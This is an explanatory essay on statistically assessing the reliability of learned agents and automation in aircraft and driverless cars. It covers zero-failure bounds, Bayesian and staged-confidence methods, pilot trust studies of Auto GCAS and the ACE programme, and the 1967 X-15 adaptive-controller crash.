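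Testing a system and fixing its faults brings smaller and smaller gains in reliability, because frequent faults appear first and the ones that remain are those that testing is worst at finding. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 units after 130. The estimate rose less than fourfold, although by then the testers had run the system almost 12 times as long.

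### The arguments of 1993

Two papers published in 1993 turned this difficulty into a general argument that testing cannot establish very high reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers running ten copies continuously would expect to wait 114,000 years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would expect to wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

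Butler and Finelli then considered predicting the failure rate from its trend. The rate falls as engineers find and fix faults, and a statistical model can extend that curve to estimate the rate of the latest version. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 after programmers removed six faults. According to the fitted curve, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years. The model can therefore predict a very low failure rate only after someone has found faults that cause failures almost as rarely.

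Another possibility is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote on each output, and each is wrong once in a million times, the vote should be wrong about three times in a trillion. That figure holds only if the programs fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and failures coincided much more often than independence would predict, because inputs that are hard for one programmer to handle correctly are hard for others too.

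Multiplying the failure rates of a learned agent and its monitor as if they were independent is the same mistake. If the agent fails on one flight in 100 and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, multiplying gives one accident in 100,000 flights. But a faulty altitude reading could make both fail at the same moment, and then the true rate would be much higher.

Littlewood and Strigini imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it work without failure for a time *t*₀. For this observer, the chance that the program will work for a further time *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when the two times are equal. Applied to flights instead of hours, the formula gives an agent with 21 clean flights about a 2 per cent chance of completing the next 1,000 without failure. This prediction is very pessimistic because it uses no evidence except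 the flights.

An observer who does start with an opinion may find that the test barely changes it. In another of their examples, the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the testers can run only 1,000 hours of tests. To conclude that the system meets this requirement, the observer has to believe it does before the test begins. They think better mathematics cannot fix this, because there is too little evidence.

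A developer could also freeze an agent and run it through a few billion simulated fights, about as many as Heron Systems used in training. If the agent never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about one in a billion per fight, but only for failures that the simulator can reproduce.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the wider system should be designed so that nobody has to claim such high reliability for its software. They cite guidelines for British nuclear power stations that allowed no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so any further safety had to come from separate equipment. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software in its most demanding safety class, but also recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate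 ultra-high reliability.

### The same calculation for cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

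This is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths and requires showing only that the cars match human drivers. If the cars are in fact 20 per cent safer, and the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of proving that they are safer, the distance rises to 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If they are only 5 per cent safer, it rises to 215 billion miles. The human death rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

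Claims about more frequent events need much less testing. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show that autonomous cars cause no more reported injuries per mile than human drivers do. For reported crashes, the equivalent figure is 1.6 million miles, which the fleet of 100 would drive in a month. For the X-62A, the comparable events are safety trips, which presumably happen much more often than accidents would. If the Air Force published the number of trips for each version of an agent, 21 flights could give useful evidence of how often the agent gets into difficulty.

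But someone would then have to show that fewer trips mean fewer accidents, and the link may be weak. A new version might stop making a common, mild mistake and still make a rare, fatal one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue against basing safety claims on a decline in how often human drivers take over, although they think the trend is useful for planning.

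### When the bound is too favourable

The 13.3 per cent figure is valid only if the flights are independent, their conditions match real use, and the software does not change. All three assumptions are doubtful for ACE.

The flights took place in three periods. Flights in the same week share an aircraft, the weather, the airspace and the habits of the test team, so a second success may provide less new evidence than the first. In the extreme case, where all the flights in a period would succeed or fail together, the 21 flights count as three and the bound is 63 per cent. The true figure is probably well below that. The error from assuming independence may not always be in the same direction, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats it as an open question whether that assumption makes reliability claims too optimistic.

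In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for converting a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. The X-62A agents did not have to find their opponent with real sensors, so the bound does not cover failures to find or identify one. Differences between test and operating conditions can also make the record worth more than it seems. Test pilots look for trouble, and a test flight full of hard manoeuvres may be more demanding than an ordinary mission, though this helps only with the kinds of difficulty the pilots thought of.

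Changes to the software weaken the figure most. The ACE team reprogrammed the agents almost daily. If the final version flew four times, its own flights give a bound of 53 per cent, and if it flew only once, the bound is 95 per cent. The earlier flights surely count as some evidence, but giving them partial weight requires a different statistical method from the zero-failure formula.

### Adding what engineers knew before the test

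Engineers know something about an aircraft before it flies, because they have analysed the design, run simulations and worked with similar systems. Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account. It starts with a *prior*, the probabilities someone assigns to possible failure rates before the test. The *likelihood* is the chance of the observed record for each possible failure rate *x*, which for *n* miles or flights without failure is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the *posterior*, which is what that person should believe after the test. From it, one can calculate the probability that the failure rate is low enough, which the classical bound does not provide.

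In a Bayesian analysis, a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds for that much detail. If an analyst chooses a prior for convenience and the test then produces no failures, the conclusion may depend mostly on that choice.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extended to driverless cars, asks for less. An assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer and uses it. For a clean record, this prior puts all of the 90 per cent exactly at ε and all of the remaining doubt just above the limit *p* that the assessor wants to establish, where a test has most trouble telling a bad system from an acceptable one. If θ is the initial confidence, the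 confidence after *n* clean miles is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues reworked the RAND example with this method. They set the goal at 100 times safer than human drivers and asked how many miles without a death would give 95 per cent confidence that the cars are at least as safe as humans. The answer is 69 million miles with 90 per cent initial confidence that the cars meet the goal, and 476 million with 10 per cent. Kalra and Paddock's figure was 275 million. Once somebody dies, this method requires many more miles than the classical one. For a claim of about four deaths per billion miles, one death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, even with 90 per cent initial confidence, compared with 243 million by the classical method.

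Most of the reduction from 275 million to 69 million comes from the initial 90 per cent confidence. Suppose, for example, that an official is 90 per cent confident that an agent fails dangerously no more than once in a million flights, and wants 95 per cent confidence in a limit of one in 100,000. The formula then requires about 83,000 clean flights instead of 300,000. After 21 clean flights, the official's confidence in that limit would have risen from 90 per cent to 90.002 per cent.

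So the official should mainly ask where the 90 per cent came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety system with no learned parts, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. This suits the X-62A well, whose trip system could support a strong prior about crashes and broken flight limits. That prior would not cover a decision to fire at the wrong aircraft, because a limit on altitude or g-force cannot detect that mistake.

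Careful engineers can also be wrong about a whole design. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of assessments made before operation that failed badly. Strigini (2025) showed in a workshop talk that even a small doubt can greatly raise the estimated risk. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the chance of an accident per mission is one in 10 million, but the chance is one in 100 if the assessor is mistaken. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, almost all from the 10 per cent chance that the assessor is mistaken.

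### Carrying evidence over to a retrained version

A retrained agent is usually meant to be better than the one it replaces. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao studied the general case, in which a "thought-to-be-better" system replaces an older one. Zhao and colleagues applied the analysis to cars. In their example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough, with the strong prior, to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Version B then replaces it. How many more miles B needs depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

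| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death that B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

An assessor who is 99 per cent confident that version B is no worse than version A still needs 19 million miles from B. At 80 per cent confidence, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, even though A's record still counts. This is because the assessor began with 90 per cent confidence that A met a very demanding goal, perhaps from analysis of its design, but has only the weaker assurance that B is probably no worse than A. If engineers repeated the analysis for B, the assessor could have a strong prior for it too.

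An official therefore has to ask how anyone could be 99 per cent sure that retraining did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. Under a formula they give, someone who starts with no opinion of a method and sees it succeed in all *n* attempts should put the probability that the next attempt succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That is 86 per cent after five successful rounds of retraining, and it takes 98 in a row to reach 99 per cent. A round counts as a success only if the new version really was no worse, which the team can rarely know for certain.

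Developers can get stronger evidence by testing every new version in all the situations that earlier versions handled. These tests are cheap to run in a simulator and should raise confidence considerably. They provide the least evidence about rare conditions that no earlier version encountered.

The same reasoning applies when the program stays the same and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle moves to an area where adverse situations make up 9 per cent of scenarios instead of 14. The assessor is initially 80 per cent confident in the safety goal and 90 per cent confident that the move does no harm. After 200 clean scenarios in the new area, confidence that the vehicle meets the required limit is 84.4 per cent with no earlier record, and about 89.9 per cent with 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area. More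 evidence from the old area adds almost nothing beyond that. Old evidence helps, but the initial assumptions limit how much. The vehicle in this example also moved to an easier place, whereas a combat aircraft that goes from a test range to a war moves to a harder one.

### Building confidence in stages

Airliners enter service without billions of hours of testing, and they are very safe. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) offers an explanation. An airliner might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by the time of the paper. The tests could not have justified confidence in all of those flights. When the aircraft entered service, though, the regulator needed confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. If those went well, the experience supported confidence in a larger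 fleet for the next six months.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turned the practice of introducing a new system in stages into a mathematical method. The operator limits use at each stage to keep the risk of an accident acceptable, and each safe stage provides evidence to support wider use in the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the core of the method as a conservative lower bound on the chance of no failures over a limited future period.

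A simple case shows why a limited period helps so much. Suppose that an official is 90 per cent sure that a system has no dangerous fault at all, and knows nothing about its failure rate *q* if it does have one. After *n* clean flights, the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is

[0.9 + 0.1(1 − *q*)²ⁿ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

For the least favourable *q*, this comes to 97.4 per cent, whatever the value of *n*. For the next 10*n* flights, it is 92.7 per cent. An operator who only doubles the total number of flights at each stage therefore has a much better guarantee than one who goes straight from a few test flights to a large fleet. On these assumptions, 21 clean flights are quite good evidence about the next 21, but for a year of weekly flights by 1,000 aircraft, they barely raise the guarantee above the 90 per cent that the official started with.

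Staging is the most practical reply to the 1993 arguments because it replaces one untestable claim with a series of smaller claims. However, the people around the first small fleet bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Staging also needs a prior belief that the system probably has no dangerous fault. Designers would struggle to justify that belief for a large neural network, so it would again have to rest mainly on the safeguards around the network.

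The method also works only if each stage resembles the next and engineers do not keep replacing the program. Robotaxis may come fairly close, since a car in a given city will drive much the same streets next year as this year. Combat aircraft are a harder case, because they may build up a long record of safe flight in peacetime without ever having to decide whether to fire while an enemy is trying to deceive them.

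## How test crews and pilots come to trust automation

Pilots become more or less willing to rely on an automatic system as they see how it behaves and hear what colleagues think of it, rather than by calculating statistical limits on its failure rate. Studies of pilots and test engineers suggest that this willingness depends mostly on what a crew can see or feel on an ordinary flight, which rarely includes dangerous failures. A crew's confidence would be a useful addition to a short test record if it followed the real failure rate.

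Researchers judge this willingness against a standard called *calibrated trust*, associated with a 2004 review by Lee and See. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) graphed it in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and a person's trust in it on the vertical. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. People above the diagonal trust the system too much and may misuse it, for instance by relying on it for a purpose its designers never intended. People below it may switch off a system that would have helped them.

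### When the F-16 takes control from its pilot

The best-documented case is the F-16's automatic pull-up system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It uses no machine learning, so it is evidence about how pilots treat automation in general, but not about how they treat a controller whose behaviour was learned rather than programmed.

Auto GCAS locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, predicts its path, and compares that path with the ground ahead. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. Hobbs and Li classify it as runtime assurance, with the human pilot in place of the unverified controller.

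Earlier systems only warned the pilot. A warning cannot help a pilot who has lost consciousness, and false alarms led pilots to turn the systems off. Niedober and colleagues cite a 2005–06 analysis of fighter and attack aircraft, which found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous warning systems.

To find out when pilots would accept an automatic recovery, the developers had test pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached their limit of comfort, and rate their anxiety. That limit depended more on time than on height. Pilots accepted a recovery that began up to 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would clear the ground, but found anything earlier a nuisance.

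This result rules out a useful warning system that never annoys pilots. Even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently, so a useful warning has to come at least 2 seconds before the last moment for recovery. Pilots find a warning too early if it comes more than 1.5 seconds before that moment. Only an automatic recovery can wait that long, and the 1.5 seconds must also allow for every error in the map, the sensors and the predicted path.

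The developers ranked their aims in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting the second aim ahead of the third made sense because a system that interfered with missions would have given pilots a reason to switch it off.

### What the count of saves leaves out

According to AFRL, Auto GCAS had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by the summer of 2020. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that in December 2026 Tal Galor, the chief executive of Lockheed Martin Israel, put the count at 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also reports three F-22s saved. Hobbs and Li gave the same F-16 figures in 2023, so either there have been no more F-16 saves since then or the public count is out of date.

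Popular Science reports that in two of the incidents the pilot had blacked out under high g-forces, and the system took over at about 2,600 feet in one and about 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery. Auto GCAS has almost certainly saved lives.

A count of saves leaves out any crash that the system failed to prevent, so it is not a success rate. The engineers whom Niedober and colleagues interviewed relied on tests showing that the system would prevent 98 per cent of such collisions. At that rate, it would succeed 12 times in a row about 78 per cent of the time, but a system that failed once in ten would still do so about 28 per cent of the time. A perfect record in 12 real emergencies would therefore be only weak evidence that a system fails 2 per cent of the time rather than 10 per cent.

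The flight tests are better evidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the team in one test programme flew 141 hours and completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries. Testers could create the danger whenever they liked by pointing the aircraft at the ground, but nobody can deliberately trigger a learned agent's faults without knowing what they are.

### Why the pilots trusted it

Twelve saves in about 12 years is about one a year, in a fleet that Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts at more than 600 American F-16s, so most pilots will never experience one. But they can observe on every flight whether the system interferes with their flying.

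The 15 test pilots interviewed for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) trusted the system mainly for its ability to avoid false alarms. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen in testing, and a manoeuvre that matched their training. Two arrows on the head-up display, which move together as a recovery approaches, helped them to anticipate it.

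Avoiding false alarms matters, but it shows very little about how many collisions a system would miss. If engineers made Auto GCAS slower to act, it would interrupt pilots less but let more aircraft hit the ground. A system that never acted would produce no false alarms and would behave perfectly on an ordinary flight. Pilots were probably right to trust Auto GCAS, because testers had checked its recoveries separately.

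Some of the trust came before any flight. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues report on what appears to be the same group of 15. Pilots said they had trusted the system more because they thought highly of the people building it. This is a sensible starting belief, since competent teams probably build safer systems. But a test pilot could carry it over to the same team's next product, including one built by a method the team understands less well.

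The interviews also revealed a reason for distrust unrelated to failures. Some decision-makers still believed that good pilots don't crash, so they saw little need for the system. Its supporters responded by presenting it as an improvement for combat as well as safety.

Fifteen test pilots, most with years of Auto GCAS experience, are not typical of the pilots who later had to fly with it. Researchers have since surveyed 142 operational Air Force pilots online and again found that trust depended on human factors, what pilots had learned about the system, and the situation. A survey of attitudes can show which factors are associated with trust, but not whether that trust is justified.

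Niedober and colleagues came closer to asking that question. They gave engineers who had worked on Auto GCAS the graph with the diagonal line and asked them to mark where they had started and where they were now. On average, the engineers moved towards the line and stopped slightly below it, which the researchers attribute to a "healthy skepticism" that the profession encourages. However, each engineer supplied both coordinates, so a mark close to the line shows only that the engineer thought their trust fitted the system. Someone who had badly misjudged the system could have put a mark in the same place.

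### Trust experiments in Air Combat Evolution

ACE, the DARPA programme behind the X-62A dogfights, is more relevant to learned agents because it was designed to study pilots' trust in them directly. Its trust research used simulators and the University of Iowa's L-29 jets. In early 2023, according to Defence Connect, the Test Pilot School was measuring how far pilots would trust an agent with a dogfight while they managed the wider battle. Malcolm Cotting, the school's director of research, said the school had just held a "Trust Capstone" event in simulators to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned. He expected trust-calibration flights in the X-62A later that year.

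Defence Connect's article doesn't give the number of pilots or any results. An official would need those details, and the same details for the L-29 flights, to use this work to argue that pilots' trust followed the agents' failure rate.

The basic idea is still promising. Pilots who have a second job to do reveal their trust by whether they look away from the dogfight or keep watching it, and this behaviour is harder to adjust than an answer on a questionnaire. To measure calibration, though, the experimenters would also have to vary how good the agent is. They could secretly give some pilots a flawed agent and others a sound one, then see whether pilots took over more often from the flawed one. If both groups looked away equally often, their trust would not be following the agent's quality. Simulators are the right place for this experiment because a pilot's failure to notice a flaw can't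 kill anyone there.

### Trust curves from an optionally piloted aircraft

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tracked trust from moment to moment in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*. The aircraft was a small two-seater that the Canadian company Ribbit had modified to taxi, take off, fly and land by itself, with a pilot supervising on board or from the ground. The company collected about 200 hours of data between 2021 and 2023. Afterwards, three test engineers and two test pilots watched cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs from their own tests, and rated how much they had trusted the system at each point, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (absolutely).

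They also reported a threshold, the level of trust they needed to leave the system in control. In this model, a person takes over when the threshold exceeds their trust. The threshold can rise for reasons unrelated to danger. On the ground, pilots sometimes became impatient and took over because the system taxied more gently than they would have.

During cruise, the system held its path more precisely than the test pilot and gave a more comfortable ride, and trust slowly grew. Just after take-off, a sudden nose-down movement made pilots distrust the system, even when the movement was safe. Some tests also required the aircraft to rock back and forth so that engineers could measure its stability. Pilots tolerated larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the system was, although they knew the system could control such movements more finely.

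Five participants are too few to estimate how pilots in general behave or how large any of these effects is. The participants also reported their trust after the event, when they knew how each flight had ended. They relied partly on when someone had disengaged the autopilot, so it is unsurprising that their curves crossed at about the moments when pilots stepped in. Five of the seven authors work for Ribbit, and the paper presents only sample sequences from normal operation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the tests to study trust, and call for controlled experiments with repeatable manoeuvres.

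The study can support the narrower claim that trust sometimes falls when nothing unsafe has happened. A few clear cases are enough to show this, and experienced test pilots provided them. The study does not compare anyone's trust with a measured failure rate, which would be hard to do with only 200 hours of flying. Even if those hours had passed without a dangerous failure, and the software had never changed, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate would still be about one every 67 hours.

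### How little a smooth flight says about rare failures

Suppose two agents fly equally smoothly in ordinary conditions. One has no dangerous fault, and the other crashes whenever it meets a condition that arises on one flight in 1,000. An observer starts by thinking either agent equally likely to be on board. After 50 smooth flights, the observer should be only about 51 per cent sure of having the safe one, because the faulty agent had a 95 per cent chance of completing 50 flights without crashing.

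Smooth flying does not change that figure, because both agents fly smoothly. But a crew on those 50 flights would have had many hours of the precise, comfortable flying that, in Wang and colleagues' study, slowly raised trust. Their trust would rise just as much with the faulty agent as with the safe one.

People can also trust or distrust a system because of how another one behaved. PsyPost describes a "pull-down effect" in drone swarms, in which one unreliable drone lowers people's trust in all of them. A crew that liked one version of an agent may make the opposite mistake and trust a retrained version that hasn't yet earned it.

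### Complacency

Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust Auto GCAS too much, believing it will always save them, may fly more aggressively and use the system as a combat tool. The arrows on the display could make this worse by showing pilots how much closer to the ground they can go.

For a supervisor, complacency usually means watching the automation less closely because it has worked well so far. Wang and colleagues' photographs show a pilot's hand hovering near the disengage switch during take-off or landing and resting elsewhere when the risk seems lower. This is a sensible use of limited attention if failures happen mainly near the ground. But a fault triggered by an unusual combination of conditions may appear in cruise, when the pilot is least ready for it.

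Overreliance on automation is also a problem in civil aviation, where the machines are much simpler. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports an American safety committee's warning that relying too heavily on the autopilot and losing skill in flying by hand can both contribute to fatal crashes into terrain. Similarly, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the operator who was supposed to be watching the road was not.

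Complacency can outweigh an improvement in the automation. Suppose that an agent makes a dangerous error once every 100 hours and an alert supervisor catches 99 per cent of these errors, leaving one accident every 10,000 hours. Engineers then reduce the agent's errors to one every 1,000 hours, but the supervisor, who now almost never has to intervene, catches only 80 per cent of them. The accident rate doubles to one every 5,000 hours.

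### What an expert crew can notice

The strongest reason to listen to crews anyway is that they can recognise trouble before it becomes a failure. A flight that nearly went wrong and one that went perfectly look the same in an accident count, but not to a test pilot. In the early ACE flights, test pilots noticed that an agent closed in too aggressively.

In the example of the two agents, suppose that the faulty agent also makes a small, odd control movement on one flight in ten, and the safe agent never does. An expert who watches for this movement and doesn't see it in 50 flights can be more than 99 per cent sure of having the safe agent, whereas the accident record alone justified only 51 per cent confidence.

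That depends on the rare fault having a visible sign in ordinary flight. An agent that tends to fly too close may well show it, but one that mistakes a particular kind of airliner for a bomber may show no sign until that airliner appears. Experts can also react to signs that don't indicate a fault, as Ribbit's pilots did when the nose dropped safely after take-off.

A test team can check how good its pilots' instincts are by asking them to write down each concern straight after the flight, before they see any data. It can then see whether the versions that worried them had more faults in simulation than the others. If the concerns do predict faults, it is evidence of fewer faults when a crew stops having any after many flights. Kendall, who said after an hour in the air that he would trust an agent with weapons, had neither the test pilots' experience nor a series of flights to compare.

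## Aircraft that adapt in flight: the X-15 crash and NASA's neural-network F-15

Fifty uneventful test flights are weaker evidence for a controller that adapts in flight than for a fixed one, because the adaptive controller may behave differently on the next flight. The best-documented evidence about adaptive controllers comes from two research aircraft. The X-15, a rocket plane run by NASA and the US Air Force, flew with one from December 1961 until a fatal crash in November 1967. In 2006, a modified F-15 flew with a neural network that learned during flight.

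The X-15's controller, the Honeywell MH-96, was much simpler than the F-15's neural network or the agents on the X-62A. It adjusted one number for each axis of movement (pitch, roll and yaw) using a rule that engineers had written and could fully explain, and it wasn't trained on data.

### How the MH-96 set its gains

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and released it. The pilot fired the rocket, climbed, and glided to a landing about 12 minutes after release. The highest flight reached about 354,200 feet. In dense air, a small movement of the tail turned the aircraft sharply. Near the top of the climb, the tail had almost no air to push against, so small rockets called reaction controls had to turn the aircraft instead.

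Such a wide range of conditions makes it hard to choose a *gain*, the number that sets how strongly a controller reacts to an error. Suppose the nose is rising 2 degrees per second faster than the pilot asked for. With a gain of 0.5, the controller moves the tail by 1 degree. That movement has too little effect in thin air, but a gain high enough for thin air makes the aircraft overshoot in dense air. The controller then overcorrects, and the aircraft starts to oscillate.

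The MH-96 was meant to keep the gain as high as the aircraft could take at every moment. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how it did this without measuring the air. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate very slightly, a sign that the system was at the edge of instability, and tried to hold it there. A filter picked out the part of the control signal at the frequency where this oscillation would appear. The rule, as Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct it, depended on the quantity

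*y* = |*f*| − *k*

where *f* is the filtered signal and *k* is the largest oscillation the engineers would accept. When *y* was positive, the MH-96 lowered the gain, and when *y* was negative, it raised it. If the aircraft descended into air where the tail was ten times as effective, the gain should have fallen to about a tenth of its earlier value.

This method did not require accurate aerodynamic data, an advantage for an aircraft that flew at speeds and altitudes few others had reached. In simulator tests, the MH-96 gave acceptable handling even to altered versions of the X-15 that no pilot could have controlled without it.

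Turbulence, electrical noise, structural vibration and sharp stick movements also contain some of the small oscillation's frequency, so they could change the filtered signal and make the gain drop too low. A large, slow signal could push the electronics to their limit and hide the small oscillation, and the gain would then keep rising past the safe value. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, report that the gain was usually some way from its ideal value, though only extreme departures mattered.

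### The record before the accident

The MH-96 had earned a good reputation in the 64 flights before the crash. Pilots rated it about as highly as the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s in most phases of flight, and preferred it outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, where it damped out oscillations earlier. According to a pilot's assessment in NASA's 1971 report, it inspired confidence and left time to check the instruments and even for "sightseeing". Thompson and Welsh found more mixed feelings. Pilots tended to distrust the system at first and appreciate it with experience, but some came to distrust it again after it had "bitten" them.

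NASA also called the MH-96's reliability in flight excellent, with only two persistent failures in 65 flights. Those flights include the one that killed the pilot. The failure count apparently covers broken components, and no component of the MH-96 had to break for the crash to happen. The count also seems to leave out two earlier flights on which the pilot briefly lost control in roll.

Those two incidents were the most important evidence in the record. The X-15 used the same pair of tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and they could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. In the incident NASA describes in detail, the pitch gain was already far too high when the pilot commanded a modest amount of pitch and some roll at the same time. The surfaces moved at full speed but still lagged behind the controller's commands, and late corrections reinforce an oscillation instead of damping it. The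 pitch commands used all the available surface movement, leaving none for roll.

At least twice in 64 flights, the gain rose so far above its safe value that the pilot lost control. An official in 1967 who asked only how often components had failed would have heard a reassuring answer. Engineers had reason to ask about the gain too, because similar oscillations had appeared on a ground simulator before the first flight. The engineers had changed the hydraulics and the gain changer to suppress those oscillations.

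The record was also short. The 64 flights lasted about 12 minutes each, roughly 13 hours in total, and by the zero-failure formula they could not rule out a fatal accident rate as high as one in 22 flights.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was making his seventh X-15 flight, to a planned height of about 250,000 feet. The flight plan resembled those of the aircraft's previous two flights. One difference was a moving probe in the right wingtip pod, for measuring shock waves. According to NASA (2015), the probe had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, so its designers assumed it would be safe at any altitude. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives the sequence of events to the second.

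One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, electricity began to arc in the probe's motor. The arcing put noise into the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams soon reported that warning lights had come on for the flight computer and the instruments.

Adams then switched his main attitude display to a second mode, which pilots used only occasionally, for precise manoeuvres. NASA notes that the instrument did not clearly show which mode it was in. He began rocking the wings, as planned, so that a camera could scan the horizon, but the aircraft rocked two or three times as far as it should have, and its nose started to drift to the right. When the climb peaked at 266,000 feet, the aircraft was pointing 15 degrees off course.

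About three minutes after release, Adams took direct control of the reaction rockets with a separate stick. Barshi and colleagues found that his responses would have been right if the display had been in its normal mode, so he was probably misreading it. He did not correct the drift. Within about half a minute of the drift resuming, the X-15 was descending sideways.

The control room had no instrument that showed which way the nose was pointing. The flight controller told Adams that he was "a little bit high" but in "real good shape". Fourteen seconds later Adams reported that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly", and 22 seconds after that he said he was in a spin.

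Engineers had no recommended way to recover an X-15 from a spin and knew nothing about how it would spin at supersonic speed. Michael Adams's X-15 came out of its spin anyway after three turns, at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving at 4.7 times the speed of sound. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, he still had a good chance of rolling upright, pulling out of the dive and landing.

About seven seconds after the spin ended, the MH-96 began driving the tail surfaces back and forth between their limits at full speed. The aircraft was falling at 160,000 feet per minute into thickening air, so the pitch gain had to drop quickly, but the oscillation kept the gain changer from lowering it. As in the two earlier incidents, the demands of one axis took away control and damping in another, but this time the aircraft did not recover. The pitching grew until the loads exceeded 15 g, and the X-15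 broke up at about 65,000 feet, 17 seconds after the oscillation began.

By this timing, the flight lasted 4 minutes and 47 seconds. NASA's biography of Adams gives 10 minutes and 35 seconds, probably from misreading the clock time 10:35 as a duration.

### Separating the controller from the other causes

The accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift because of distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. It held that the electrical disturbance had degraded control and added to his workload, and that the MH-96 had then caused the break-up.

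In later NASA work, Barshi and colleagues put less of the blame on Adams. They found no evidence that disorientation had harmed his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They fault managers for not requiring tests of the probe in high-altitude conditions. They also fault ground control for not ending the mission despite erratic data, the pilot's report of warning lights and a staff member's report of a control problem. If ground control had ended it, they think Adams could very probably have recovered the aircraft.

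The MH-96 controller's part in the crash is clearest in the final oscillation. The electrical noise had stopped 44 seconds before the oscillation began, and the aircraft was already out of the spin. Neither the probe nor the misread display was still contributing, and the loads that broke up the aircraft came from tail movements that the MH-96 commanded.

The MH-96 had also made the earlier trouble worse. Thompson and Welsh show that electrical noise repeatedly drove its gains too low and slowed their return, although engineers had believed that the MH-96 was isolated from other electrical systems. The same gains determined when the MH-96 turned on the reaction rockets, which probably explains why the rockets worked only intermittently while Adams was rocking the wings. The noise could have affected a fixed-gain controller in other ways, but it could not have changed that controller's gains.

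Adams could also have prevented the break-up by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control of the rockets. He was supposed to do this, but the evidence suggests that he forgot. Barshi and colleagues think the final oscillation would probably not have occurred if he had remembered. A manual switch is a weak safeguard, though, if the pilot is most likely to need it when he is overloaded and misreading his instruments.

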